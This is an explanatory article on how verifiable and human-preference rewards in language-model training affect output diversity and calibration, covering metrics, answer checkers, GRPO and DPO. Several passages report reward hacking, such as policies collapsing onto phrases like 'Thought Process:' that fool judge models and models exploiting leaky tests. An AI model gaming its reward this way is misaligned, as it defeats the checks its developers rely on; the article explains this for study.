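# Verifiable rewards and human-preference rewards: what each does to the diversity and calibration of language models

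## The two kinds of reward, and how variety and calibration are measured

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It first learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Its developers then train it to answer questions and follow instructions. Much of this later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes an answer, a procedure gives it a score (the reward), and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable.

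Rewards come mainly from two sources. A *verifiable reward* comes from checking an answer against something known, such as an answer key, a set of tests for a program or a proof checker. A *preference reward* comes from predicting which answer people, or a model standing in for them, would prefer. Training with the first is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and training with the second is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

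Training with either kind of reward can reduce a model's diversity, so that it gives fewer different answers when asked the same question many times. It can also worsen the model's calibration, which is how closely its confidence matches how often it is right. It is hard to tell how much the source of the reward contributes to either change, because the training data and the algorithm usually change along with it.

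RLHF moved from control problems to summarization and instruction following, and became widely known with the release of ChatGPT (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Lambert, Morrison and colleagues named RLVR in *Tülu 3* (2024). The method spread after January 2025, when DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that training with rule-based checks alone had raised a base model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, from 15.6% to 77.9%.

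### One model, stage by stage

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (*Olmo 3*, 2025) released the data and intermediate models for every stage of training.

Pretraining produces a base model by teaching it to predict the next token in up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text. Training lowers the sum of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that followed. The Olmo base models were trained on a further 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and question answering, including some instructions and worked reasoning, so even a base model may have seen many example answers.

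Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same loss on different text. The Olmo 3 Think models, which write out their reasoning before answering, were trained to imitate about 2.3 million example answers, most of them generated by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as the better. In classic RLHF, human raters mark the pairs, a separate network (the reward model) learns from them to score any answer, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to score higher. Olmo 3 instead uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on the pairs without a reward model. In the 200,000 pairs for its Think models, the better answer always comes from a large model, Qwen3 32B, and the worse one from a very small model from the same family, Qwen3 0.6B. No rater compared these answers, so human taste cannot by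 itself explain a loss of variety at this stage.

The last stage, RLVR, uses about 105,000 prompts. For mathematics, a program compares the final answer with a reference and returns 1 or 0. For code, it runs tests, and for instructions with checkable conditions, it checks whether the answer meets them. But about a fifth of the prompts are general chat, where another language model rates the answer between 0 and 1, sometimes by comparing it with a reference answer.

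Such mixtures are common. The full DeepSeek-R1 model was trained with learned preference rewards in its last 400 steps, and the paper *DeepSeek-R1* warns that more such steps may lead to reward hacking, meaning answers that score well without being good. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, train a single language-model judge to supply the reward for both checkable and uncheckable tasks. The label "RLVR" is therefore little help in telling whether preferences also shaped a model.

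The table gives the 32-billion-parameter Think model's scores after each training stage. The last column is for Olmo 3.1, a later version whose reinforcement learning ran for 2,300 steps instead of 750.

| Benchmark | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR | After longer RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
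| AlpacaEval 2 (how often a judge model prefers the answer to a rival's) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

The score on AlpacaEval, the preference-like benchmark, rises by more than nine points during preference training and then loses that entire gain during RLVR, while scores on the checkable benchmarks keep rising. Repeated runs of AlpacaEval differ by only about 1.2 points, so noise is unlikely to explain the drop. These results come from one model family trained with one recipe.

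### Policy, reward, entropy and the KL penalty

For any prompt *x*, a language model gives a probability to every possible answer *y*. In reinforcement learning this distribution is the *policy*, and it is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The reward *r*(*x*, *y*) is a single number for a prompt and an answer. In Tülu 3 the verifiable reward had two values:

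$$r(x,y) = \begin{cases} 10 & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

All correct answers get the same reward under this rule. A reward model learned from preferences can give an answer any score, so two equally correct answers will nearly always get different scores. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only the differences between such scores are meaningful, because comparisons don't determine the absolute level.

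*Entropy* measures how spread out the policy is:

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log \pi(y \mid x)$$

A policy that splits its probability evenly between two answers has an entropy of 0.69, using natural logarithms. With a 90/10 split the entropy is 0.33, and when the policy is certain of one answer it is 0.

The *KL penalty*, short for Kullback–Leibler, measures how far training has moved the policy from a reference policy, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning:

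$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Going from an even split to 90% and 10% costs 0.37. Training then maximizes the expected reward minus this cost, with a weight β that the developers choose:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Lambert and colleagues kept this RLHF objective but replaced the reward model with a checking function. In principle, then, one could change only the source of the reward.

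The KL penalty is meant to prevent reward hacking by keeping the policy near its starting point, but in practice recent work sometimes omits it (*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026). Olmo 3 has no KL term in its RLVR stage. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained with only rule-based rewards, had a β of 0.001, and its developers replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps, so the penalty applied only to changes since the last replacement. When an RLHF model is compared with an RLVR model, the two therefore often differ in their KL penalty as well, which is strong for the first and weak or absent for the second.

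### Diversity, and why its measures disagree

A model's diversity is the variety among its answers to the same prompt. Researchers measure it by sampling several answers, often sixteen, and comparing them. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) used several measures of diversity to study thirteen Olmo 3 models on fifteen tasks in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*

Lexical variety is about words. Their version counts the distinct word sequences of one to five tokens across the answers and divides by the number that chance would produce in a text of that length. With *U* distinct sequences among *T* in all, and a vocabulary of *V* tokens, it is

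$$\mathrm{EAD} = \frac{U}{V\left[1 - \left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{T}\right]}$$

averaged over the five lengths. EAD stands for expectation-adjusted distinct.

Embedding distance is about meaning. A separate network turns each answer into a list of numbers, its embedding *e*, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Diversity is then one minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs of the *K* answers:

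$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i, e_j)$$

The effective number of distinct answers, or Vendi score, uses the same similarities. One arranges them in a table, divides by *K*, takes the eigenvalues λ and computes

$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

This is the exponential of an entropy. It equals 1 when all the answers are the same and *K* when no two have anything in common.

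Lastly, pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. If *c* of *n* samples are correct, the standard estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

At *k* = 1 this is ordinary accuracy. At large *k* it measures coverage, the share of problems the model can solve at all. An answer with a 1% chance on each try has a 92% chance of turning up at least once in 256 tries.

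These measures can give very different results for the same set of replies. Suppose we ask a model sixteen times for the capital of Australia, and it words each reply differently ("Sydney", "The capital is Sydney", "That would be Sydney, in New South Wales") but always names Sydney. Lexical variety is high, but embedding distance is close to zero and the effective number of answers is close to one. Pass@16 is zero because the capital is Canberra.

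A model might instead reply with only the name of a city, giving Sydney ten times, Canberra five times and Melbourne once. It uses only three words, so its vocabulary is far less varied. But if we treat the three cities as completely different from one another, its embedding distance is 0.54 and its effective number of answers is 2.3. Its pass@4 is 0.82 and its pass@16 is 1.

Real models show the same disagreement between measures. On a story-writing task, Karouzos and colleagues found that lexical variety rose from 0.23 in the Olmo 3 base model to 0.80 in the finished Think model, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The wording became more varied while the stories became more similar. Lexical variety alone would have suggested that training made the model more diverse.

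Raising *k* in pass@*k* can also reverse the ranking of two models. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the Think model scored higher than its sister model Instruct with one attempt (87.7% against 81.2%) but lower with sixteen (95.7% against 98.2%).

Every such number also depends on the sampling temperature and on whether wrong answers count. Temperature sharpens or flattens the policy's output probabilities when it generates text. Karouzos and colleagues set it to 0.6 for all models, although the recommended value for the base model is 1.0. If wrong answers count, a model that makes many different mistakes scores as diverse, and correcting those mistakes lowers its score even though users lose nothing they would miss. For tasks with checkable answers, it therefore makes sense to also measure diversity among the correct answers alone.

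### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Testing this requires a measure of the model's confidence, and *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways to get one.

*Token probability* uses π(*y* | *x*), the probability the model assigned to its answer, as the confidence. It needs no extra samples, but it mixes uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the phrasing. A model that splits its probability evenly between "Sydney" and "The capital is Sydney" gets a confidence of 50% for either, even though all its probability is on the same city.

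*Agreement among repeated samples* takes the share of samples that give the same answer. This removes the problem of phrasing and costs more computation.

*Stated confidence* is a percentage that the model writes next to its answer. It is easy to read if the model uses the scale as intended. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes a small Qwen model whose stated confidence settled near 10 out of 100 and stayed there for hundreds of training steps while its accuracy improved. Its written comments on its own answers were often very confident, so the model was probably treating the scale as running from 0 to 10.

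The usual summary figure is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\big|$$

Take 100 answers in three bins.

| Answers in bin | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
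|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.55 | 13 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 30 | 0.75 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| 50 | 0.95 | 35 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

The ECE is 0.19. The model is underconfident in the lowest bin and overconfident in the other two. Ma and colleagues also report a variant, positive calibration error, which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. Here it is 0.17. They report it because ECE can fall during reinforcement learning even when the model has learned nothing about its own uncertainty. If a model is always almost certain, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy shrinks simply because its accuracy rises.

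ECE also does not measure whether a model's confidence distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones. The 100 answers above are 66% correct overall, so a model that assigned every answer the same 66% confidence would have an ECE of zero.

The *Brier score* deals with this. It is the average squared difference between the confidence *c* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

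$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(c_i - o_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. If every answer in a bin has that bin's average confidence, the model in the table scores 0.26, and the one that always reports 66% confidence scores 0.22. If a third model reports 95% confidence on half its answers and 37% on the rest, and is right at exactly those rates, its ECE is zero, like that of the 66% model, but its Brier score is 0.14. The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that reporting the true probability gives the best expected score. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the expected score is 0.21 at 70% confidence and 0.30 at 100%.

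### Why narrower answers mean higher confidence

When confidence is measured from repeated samples, diversity and calibration both depend on how often each answer appears. The model that named Sydney in all sixteen samples has 100% confidence in that wrong answer, while the one that named it ten times has 63%. If a model's samples never disagree on any question, its confidence is always 100% and its ECE equals its error rate. Narrowing the range of answers raises confidence, and it causes overconfidence only to the extent that accuracy doesn't rise to match.

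Majority voting, which picks the most frequent of several sampled answers, shows how much the samples disagree. On a set of school mathematics problems, Karouzos and colleagues found that voting over sixteen samples raised the Olmo 3 base model's accuracy by 24 points but the Think model's by only 0.4. The Think model was already right 93% of the time, and its sixteen answers were nearly identical. On TruthfulQA, which asks questions about popular misconceptions, voting made every model less accurate because the most frequent answer was often the misconception. RLVR does not always remove all disagreement, however. Voting raised DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 77.9% to 86.7%, which could not have happened if its samples had all given the same answer.

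Confidence measured by token probability is similarly linked to diversity, and it rises even when only the phrasing becomes less varied. A reward for correctness alone allows an optimal policy to put all its probability on a single correct answer but does not require it, because a policy that spreads its probability over all the correct answers earns the same reward. Ma and colleagues make a stronger claim, that overconfidence is built into such a reward because, without a term that rewards entropy, any optimal policy puts all its probability on one correct answer. Their proof shows only that such a policy is one of the optimal ones.

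Stated confidence has no such arithmetic tie to variety. A model can give the same answer sixteen times and write "60%" after each.

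## How verifiable rewards are made, from answer keys to textbook statements

A verifiable reward needs a trusted reference and a procedure for checking answers against it, and either can be wrong. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of such errors and concluded that the kind of error matters more for training than its frequency. Errors also matter for diversity, because a checker that accepts only some correct answers rewards a particular way of writing as well as correctness.

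### Matching a final answer

The simplest checker finds the final answer in an agreed place, such as a box at the end, tidies the notation and compares the result with an answer key. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) gives the usual reward as

$$R(y) = a \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{answer}(y) = y^*] + R_{\text{format}}(y)$$

The first term is *a* if the answer matches the key *y*\* and zero otherwise, and the second rewards following the required format. Neither term depends on whether the reasoning is sound.

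Such programs rarely accept a wrong mathematical answer, but they often reject a right one. Gupta and Joshi report that at least 99% of the mathematical answers the programs accept are right, but that they accept only 86% to 93% of right mathematical answers and 35% to 58% of right answers to general science questions. *General-Reasoner* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a question about the work needed to push a box. The answer key had "4.9 J", and the checker rejected the model's answer of "4.9 N·m", which is the same quantity.

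The share of correct answers that a mathematics checker accepts depends heavily on its settings. Four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the key. Long expressions cause particular trouble. Aggarwal and colleagues collected 168 cases in which a popular rule-based checker disagreed with o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. According to human labels, o3 was right in 94% of them.

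### Running tests and checking proofs

For code, the checker runs the program on a set of inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. It misses any fault that those inputs don't trigger. When researchers gave the HumanEval programming problems 80 times as many tests, measured pass@*k* fell by as much as 28.9%. But a longer test set can also reject correct programs. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, the original tests accepted 15.3% of samples that a longer set rejected, but inspection showed that only about half of those samples were wrong. Gupta and Joshi also describe a training run in which leaky tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but left accuracy on other problems almost unchanged. A model can also learn to cheat on tests deliberately.

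A proof checker such as Lean checks the reasoning in a proof written in a formal language, step by step, but it can't determine whether the formal statement means what the problem's author intended. A careless translation might produce the statement that every natural number below zero is prime. Lean would accept a proof of this, since there are no such numbers. An audit of five formal benchmarks produced 4,833 findings, including empty statements of this kind and statements that can't be proved.

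### Using a model as the checker

A language model can recognize that two differently written answers are the same. Ma, Liu and colleagues trained a small one, with 1.5 billion parameters, on judgments by Google's Gemini 2.0. It receives the question, the reference answer and the short final answer to be checked, then writes a few lines of reasoning and ends with true or false. Of 50,000 answers that Gemini had judged correct, the small model accepted 78.7% and a rule-based checker accepted 22.2%. This comparison leaves out the answers that Gemini judged wrong, so it doesn't show how many wrong answers the small model accepts. In a 120-step training run, replacing the rule-based checker with the small model raised the trained model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, from 58.1% to 60.1%.

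Letting wrong answers through is the usual weakness of model-based checkers. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, one of them accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones. If such errors are random, they shrink the average difference in reward between right and wrong answers by the factor

$$J = 1 - P(\text{accept} \mid \text{wrong}) - P(\text{reject} \mid \text{right})$$

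which is 0.50 for the model and 0.90 for the rules. Random errors mostly slow learning down. Errors that the policy can learn to trigger are much more dangerous. Some judge models approve an answer that consists of a single colon, or of an opening such as "Thought Process:". In one training run, 94% of all outputs turned into that phrase.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) therefore recommends using rules where they are precise and complete, and combining rules with a model elsewhere. It recommends models that classify an answer directly over models that write out a judgment, because the direct classifiers are harder to fool.

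A model that checks answers differs from a reward model, which scores the whole response without using a reference answer, as Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where and What to Reward?* But a reward based on a checker may still favor some correct answers over others. In General-Reasoner, a correct answer earns 1, minus a penalty of up to 0.5 if its length differs from the reference's, so one correct answer can earn 0.5 and another 1.

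### Recorded outcomes

A forecast has no answer key when the model makes it. If the question is whether a river will flood before June, the checker has to wait to see what happens and then compare the forecast with the outcome. The alternative is to use an old question whose outcome the model can't have read about.

A single outcome is weak evidence of how good a forecast was. Suppose the true chance of a flood was 70%. A reward for the right yes-or-no answer gives "certainly yes" full credit if the river floods and none if it doesn't. This reward separates good judgment from luck only over many questions, and it doesn't require the model to state a probability. If the model does state one, developers can base the reward on the Brier score instead, which on average favors an honest forecast of 70%.

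### Right answers from bad reasoning

A student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. Any checker that compares only final answers will reward this method.

Training can make such cases more common. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) reports that RLVR raised the accuracy of models that reason about images and text, but the share of answers that were both correct and consistent with their own reasoning stayed at 47.4%. That share reached 54.7% when the reward also ranked the correct answers to each prompt against one another. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) uses another test, in which a second model tries to predict the answer from the question and the reasoning.

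*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that rewarding correct answers still favors sound reasoning. This is plausible where sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning. But the reward does little to discourage bad reasoning on questions with few possible answers, where such reasoning often reaches the right one by chance.

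### Turning one textbook sentence into a reward

Most text comes without an answer key, but its later words can serve as the key for predictions made from the earlier ones. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this method with the sentence "Electric force grows with charge size and decreases with distance squared." The model is given the text up to "charge", reasons, and then predicts what comes next. A prediction earns 1 if it exactly matches the start of the real continuation and stops at the end of a token, so "size" and "size and" both earn 1. "Magnitude" earns 0 because it doesn't match, although it would be just as true.

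They trained a 14-billion-parameter model this way on 4,428 competition mathematics problems with their solutions, skipping tokens that were easy to guess. The trained model predicted 23.8% of the hardest tokens correctly, compared with 20.4% for the original model when it predicted them directly. The original model got only 1.4% right when it reasoned first, so a large part of the training went into making reasoning useful for this task.

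The exact-match reward also favors different probabilities than ordinary pretraining does. Suppose "size" follows in 60% of similar texts and "magnitude" in 40%. Pretraining loss is lowest when the model gives them probabilities of 60% and 40%. Under the exact-match reward, a model that chooses between them in those proportions earns 0.52 on average, while one that always writes "size" earns 0.60.

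*Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) rewards a model for predicting a whole sentence instead of a token. The model predicts either the next sentence or a missing one between two passages, and a second model judges whether the prediction means the same as the original. A paraphrase such as "The force rises with the charges and falls with the square of the distance" would therefore earn a reward of 1. At first the prediction had to match exactly one sentence, but models often wrote several. The final rule accepts any prediction whose meaning matches the beginning of the text that follows. For a 4-billion-parameter model, this training raised pass@1 on AIME 2024 from 20.6% to 27.2% and pass@8 from 40.3% to 45.3%, so the gain in accuracy did not reduce coverage at eight samples.

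*Golden Goose* (Lu, Acuna and colleagues, 2026) makes the task multiple choice, so the program doesn't have to judge wording. GPT-5 hides an important step in a text and writes wrong alternatives in the same style. In our sentence, it might hide "decreases with distance squared" and offer alternatives such as "decreases with distance" and "decreases with distance cubed". The model picks a letter, and the program compares it with the right one. The hidden passages are usually longer than this. In one example, GPT-5 hides a chemical equation for ammonia in water, and a wrong option differs from it by a single ion.

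With three options, models mostly found the answer by spotting flaws in the wrong ones. With no options, a heavily trained small model failed every attempt on more than 83% of the tasks, largely because it solved the original problem from scratch instead of filling the gap. With nine options, it got some attempts right and some wrong on over 70% of the tasks, and only such tasks are useful for training. But even a model that guesses at random would be right at least once in eight attempts on 61% of nine-option questions.

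Lu and colleagues made more than 700,000 tasks in this way and used them to train a 4-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving on existing data. Its average mathematics score rose from 71.7% to 73.8%, while further training on the old data alone lowered it to 70.4%. The run with new tasks lasted 270 steps, and the run without them lasted 156.

Researchers disagree about how much multiple-choice training helps models with other kinds of questions. Fan, Wang and Liu (2025), in *MegaScience*, found that models trained on multiple-choice science questions did well on such questions but struggled with calculations. Aggarwal and colleagues got their best results when they left out multiple-choice data. They also found that removing the options from a set of mathematics and engineering questions lowered o3's score from 69.1% to 62.9%, which suggests that models use the options as clues.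 *Golden Goose*, however, reports gains mainly on tests without options, possibly because its tasks were mixed with a large set of ordinary ones.

### Questions drawn from books and the web

The more usual approach is to extract questions that already have answers. Fan and colleagues split 12,800 university textbooks into short chunks and used a language model to extract 945,000 question-answer pairs. They kept about 652,000 after removing duplicates, defective pairs and overlaps with common benchmarks. Mathematics supplied 12% of the books but 65% of the final pairs, because mathematics textbooks contain far more exercises with solutions. Fan and colleagues used the pairs for supervised fine-tuning, but they can also serve as answer keys for reinforcement learning. Our sentence could yield the question "What happens to the electric force if the distance doubles?", with the answer "It falls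 to a quarter."

Ma, Liu and colleagues started from about 5 million web entries, went back to the original pages to find answers written by people, and kept questions with short, checkable answers. Gemini then answered each question eight times. They dropped a question if all eight answers were right, since it was too easy, or if all eight were wrong, since the answer key was probably faulty. This left about 230,000 questions. The filter must also have removed some good questions that were too hard for Gemini.

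### Textbook errors and alternative wordings

If the book has a misprint and says that the force "decreases with distance", all of these methods will reward the misprint. Fan and colleagues had a model remove answers with contradictory reasoning or missing information, but a consistent mistake can pass that filter. They also had a model rewrite many of the answers, which can introduce errors that weren't in the book.

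Faulty answer keys are common even in carefully made datasets. Gupta and Joshi report that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval are wrong. Training can tolerate many such errors, though how many depends on the model. When researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. A Llama model of similar size collapsed with 30% reversed.

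A misprinted answer does the most harm when it matches a mistake the model already makes now and then, because training rewards that mistake and makes it more frequent. If the model never gives the misprinted answer, no attempt earns a reward and the model learns nothing from the question.

An answer key can be correct but incomplete, because the same answer can be worded in different ways. Exact matching marks every other wording wrong. A model-based checker accepts most of them but makes some mistakes. Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem, but they give the model no practice in writing the answer. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) drops the checker and rewards the model for assigning a high probability to the reference answer.

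### References for open-ended writing

An essay or a piece of advice has no single right answer. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, use example answers instead, in a method they call RLVRR (reinforcement learning with verifiable reference-based rewards). Half of the reward is for content. A language model lists the key points of each example and the keywords that express them, and a program looks for those keywords in the new answer. For *M* key points, with keyword sequences *K* from the example *z* and the answer *y*, the content reward is

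$$r_c = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{\text{len}\big(\text{LCS}(K_z^m, K_y^m)\big)}{\max\big(\text{len}(K_z^m),\, \text{len}(K_y^m)\big)}$$

LCS, the longest common subsequence, is the longest series of keywords that appears in both texts in the same order. If the example has "charge, distance, squared" and the answer has "distance, squared, charge", the longest shared series is "distance, squared" and the score is 2/3, although both sentences may be equally true. To reduce this penalty for word order, the method uses three examples and takes the best score for each key point.

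The other half is for style. The language model writes small Python programs that check properties such as length and formatting, and each program has a weight.

The order of the keywords was essential. When Jiang and colleagues counted keywords without checking their order, the trained model wrote very long answers that packed in as many as possible, and its average score on five open-ended benchmarks dropped from 31.1 to 17.8. Using one example instead of three lowered the average by only 0.4 points.

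They also compared diversity by sampling five answers per prompt and computing Self-BLEU, which measures how many word sequences the answers share. Lower scores mean more varied answers. The score was 24.0 with RLVRR, 23.9 with a reward model trained on preferences, and 23.7 for the developer's own instruction-tuned model. The paper concludes that RLVRR improves diversity relative to other rewards, but these scores show no difference between RLVRR and the preference reward. Since those two runs used the same prompts and algorithm, this is some evidence that the source of the reward need not change lexical variety. Self-BLEU doesn't measure whether the ideas became more alike. The examples came from GPT-4o-mini, a chat model, so the "verifiable" reward also reflected that model's taste.

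### GRPO with eight answers

Most of the training runs above use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) to update the model from its rewards. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, traces GRPO to the DeepSeekMath paper, which introduced it to avoid the need for a critic, a second network that predicts how much reward to expect. GRPO estimates the expected reward from the other answers to the same prompt.

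Suppose the policy writes eight answers to one question, and the checker gives 1 to two of them and 0 to six. The mean reward is 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each answer's *advantage* is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation:

$$A_{\text{correct}} = \frac{1 - 0.25}{0.433} = 1.73 \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{0 - 0.25}{0.433} = -0.58$$

The eight advantages add up to zero. A reward of 10 for a correct answer would give the same advantages as a reward of 1, because the division removes the scale.

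Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage, including the tokens of any bad reasoning in a correct answer. For *G* answers, the algorithm then maximizes

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_t \Big[\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)A_i\big) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\Big]$$

Here ρ is the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability when the answer was sampled. The objective increases when ρ rises for tokens in the two correct answers or falls for tokens in the six wrong ones. The clip limits each update, so with ε = 0.2, raising a token's probability by more than 20% does not increase the objective further.

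The size of the push depends on how many answers in the group are correct.

| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none present | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none present |

If all eight answers get the same reward, the model learns nothing from the question. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, filters out these questions. Another variant, Dr. GRPO, does not divide by the standard deviation or by answer length. Dividing by the standard deviation also affects the trained model's confidence.

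Checker errors change these advantages. If the checker wrongly rejects one of the two correct answers because of its unusual notation, that answer's advantage falls from 1.73 to −0.38 and the other's rises to 2.65. Training then makes that notation rarer, even though the answer was correct. If the checker instead accepts one of the six wrong answers, that answer and the two correct ones each get an advantage of 1.29.

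GRPO also directly rewards only answers it has sampled. A correct method that the policy uses 5% of the time will be missing from about two-thirds of groups of eight answers.

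## How preference rewards are made, and what raters' habits put into them

A request such as "write a poem about rain" has no answer key, but people can still say which of two poems they like better. Preference rewards start from such choices. Liu, Shi and Sun note that people often find comparing answers much easier than writing an ideal one.

### From a choice to a score

Liu, Shi and Sun take an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's reactions to many language models. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another replied that it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, noted that political positions change, and suggested checking a recent source. The person preferred the second reply. Training uses only the question, the two answers and the winner.

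The standard way to turn choices into scores is the *Bradley–Terry model* of 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score *r*, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Solving for the gap gives ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)). If 75% of raters prefer the first answer, the gap is ln 3, or about 1.1. An even split gives a gap of 0, and a 90% preference gives about 2.2.

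A reward model is usually a pretrained language model whose last layer developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number. For each pair, with winner *y*<sub>w</sub> and loser *y*<sub>l</sub>, training lowers the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Suppose 100 raters compare the same two answers and 75 pick the first. The average loss is 0.69 at a reward gap of 0, 0.56 at 1.1 and 0.80 at 3. The best fit is the gap of 1.1, which reproduces the raters' 75–25 split. But if the dataset records only one winner per pair, the loss on that pair keeps falling as the gap widens, and only the need to fit similar pairs limits the gap.

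In reinforcement learning, the finished reward model replaces the checker. Early systems mostly used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits the size of each update as GRPO does but also trains a critic. The change of reward matters even if the algorithm stays the same. With a simple checker, the model learns nothing from a GRPO group of eight correct answers, but a reward model might give 1.1 to the four answers with bullet points and 1.0 to the four without. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if a checker had marked the four answers without bullet points wrong.

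### The same pairs without a reward model

DPO can do without a reward model because the reinforcement learning objective with a KL penalty of weight β has a known solution. The best possible policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

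The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one answer's reward from another's. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry loss leaves an expression that contains only the policy and the reference model:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

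Training therefore makes the winner more probable relative to the loser. With β = 0.1, a 75% preference requires the term in brackets to reach ln 3 / 0.1, or about 11. This multiplies the odds of the winner against the loser by about 59,000, which is an increase of under 6% per token when spread over a 200-token answer.

DPO keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption that a single score for each answer explains all raters' choices. Basic DPO also learns only from answers already in the dataset, while online versions sample new answers from the current policy and use a reward model to select the preferred ones.

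### AI judges in place of raters

Many of the "human" preferences in these datasets come from language models. UltraFeedback, a widely used set, has about 64,000 prompts with four answers each. GPT-4 scored every answer for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and those scores determine which answers count as preferred. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes a collection of 700,000 pairs that mixes UltraFeedback with human-labeled sets and was used to train several strong open reward models. A habit that appears after preference training may therefore come from GPT-4 rather than from people.

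### What one score does with many raters

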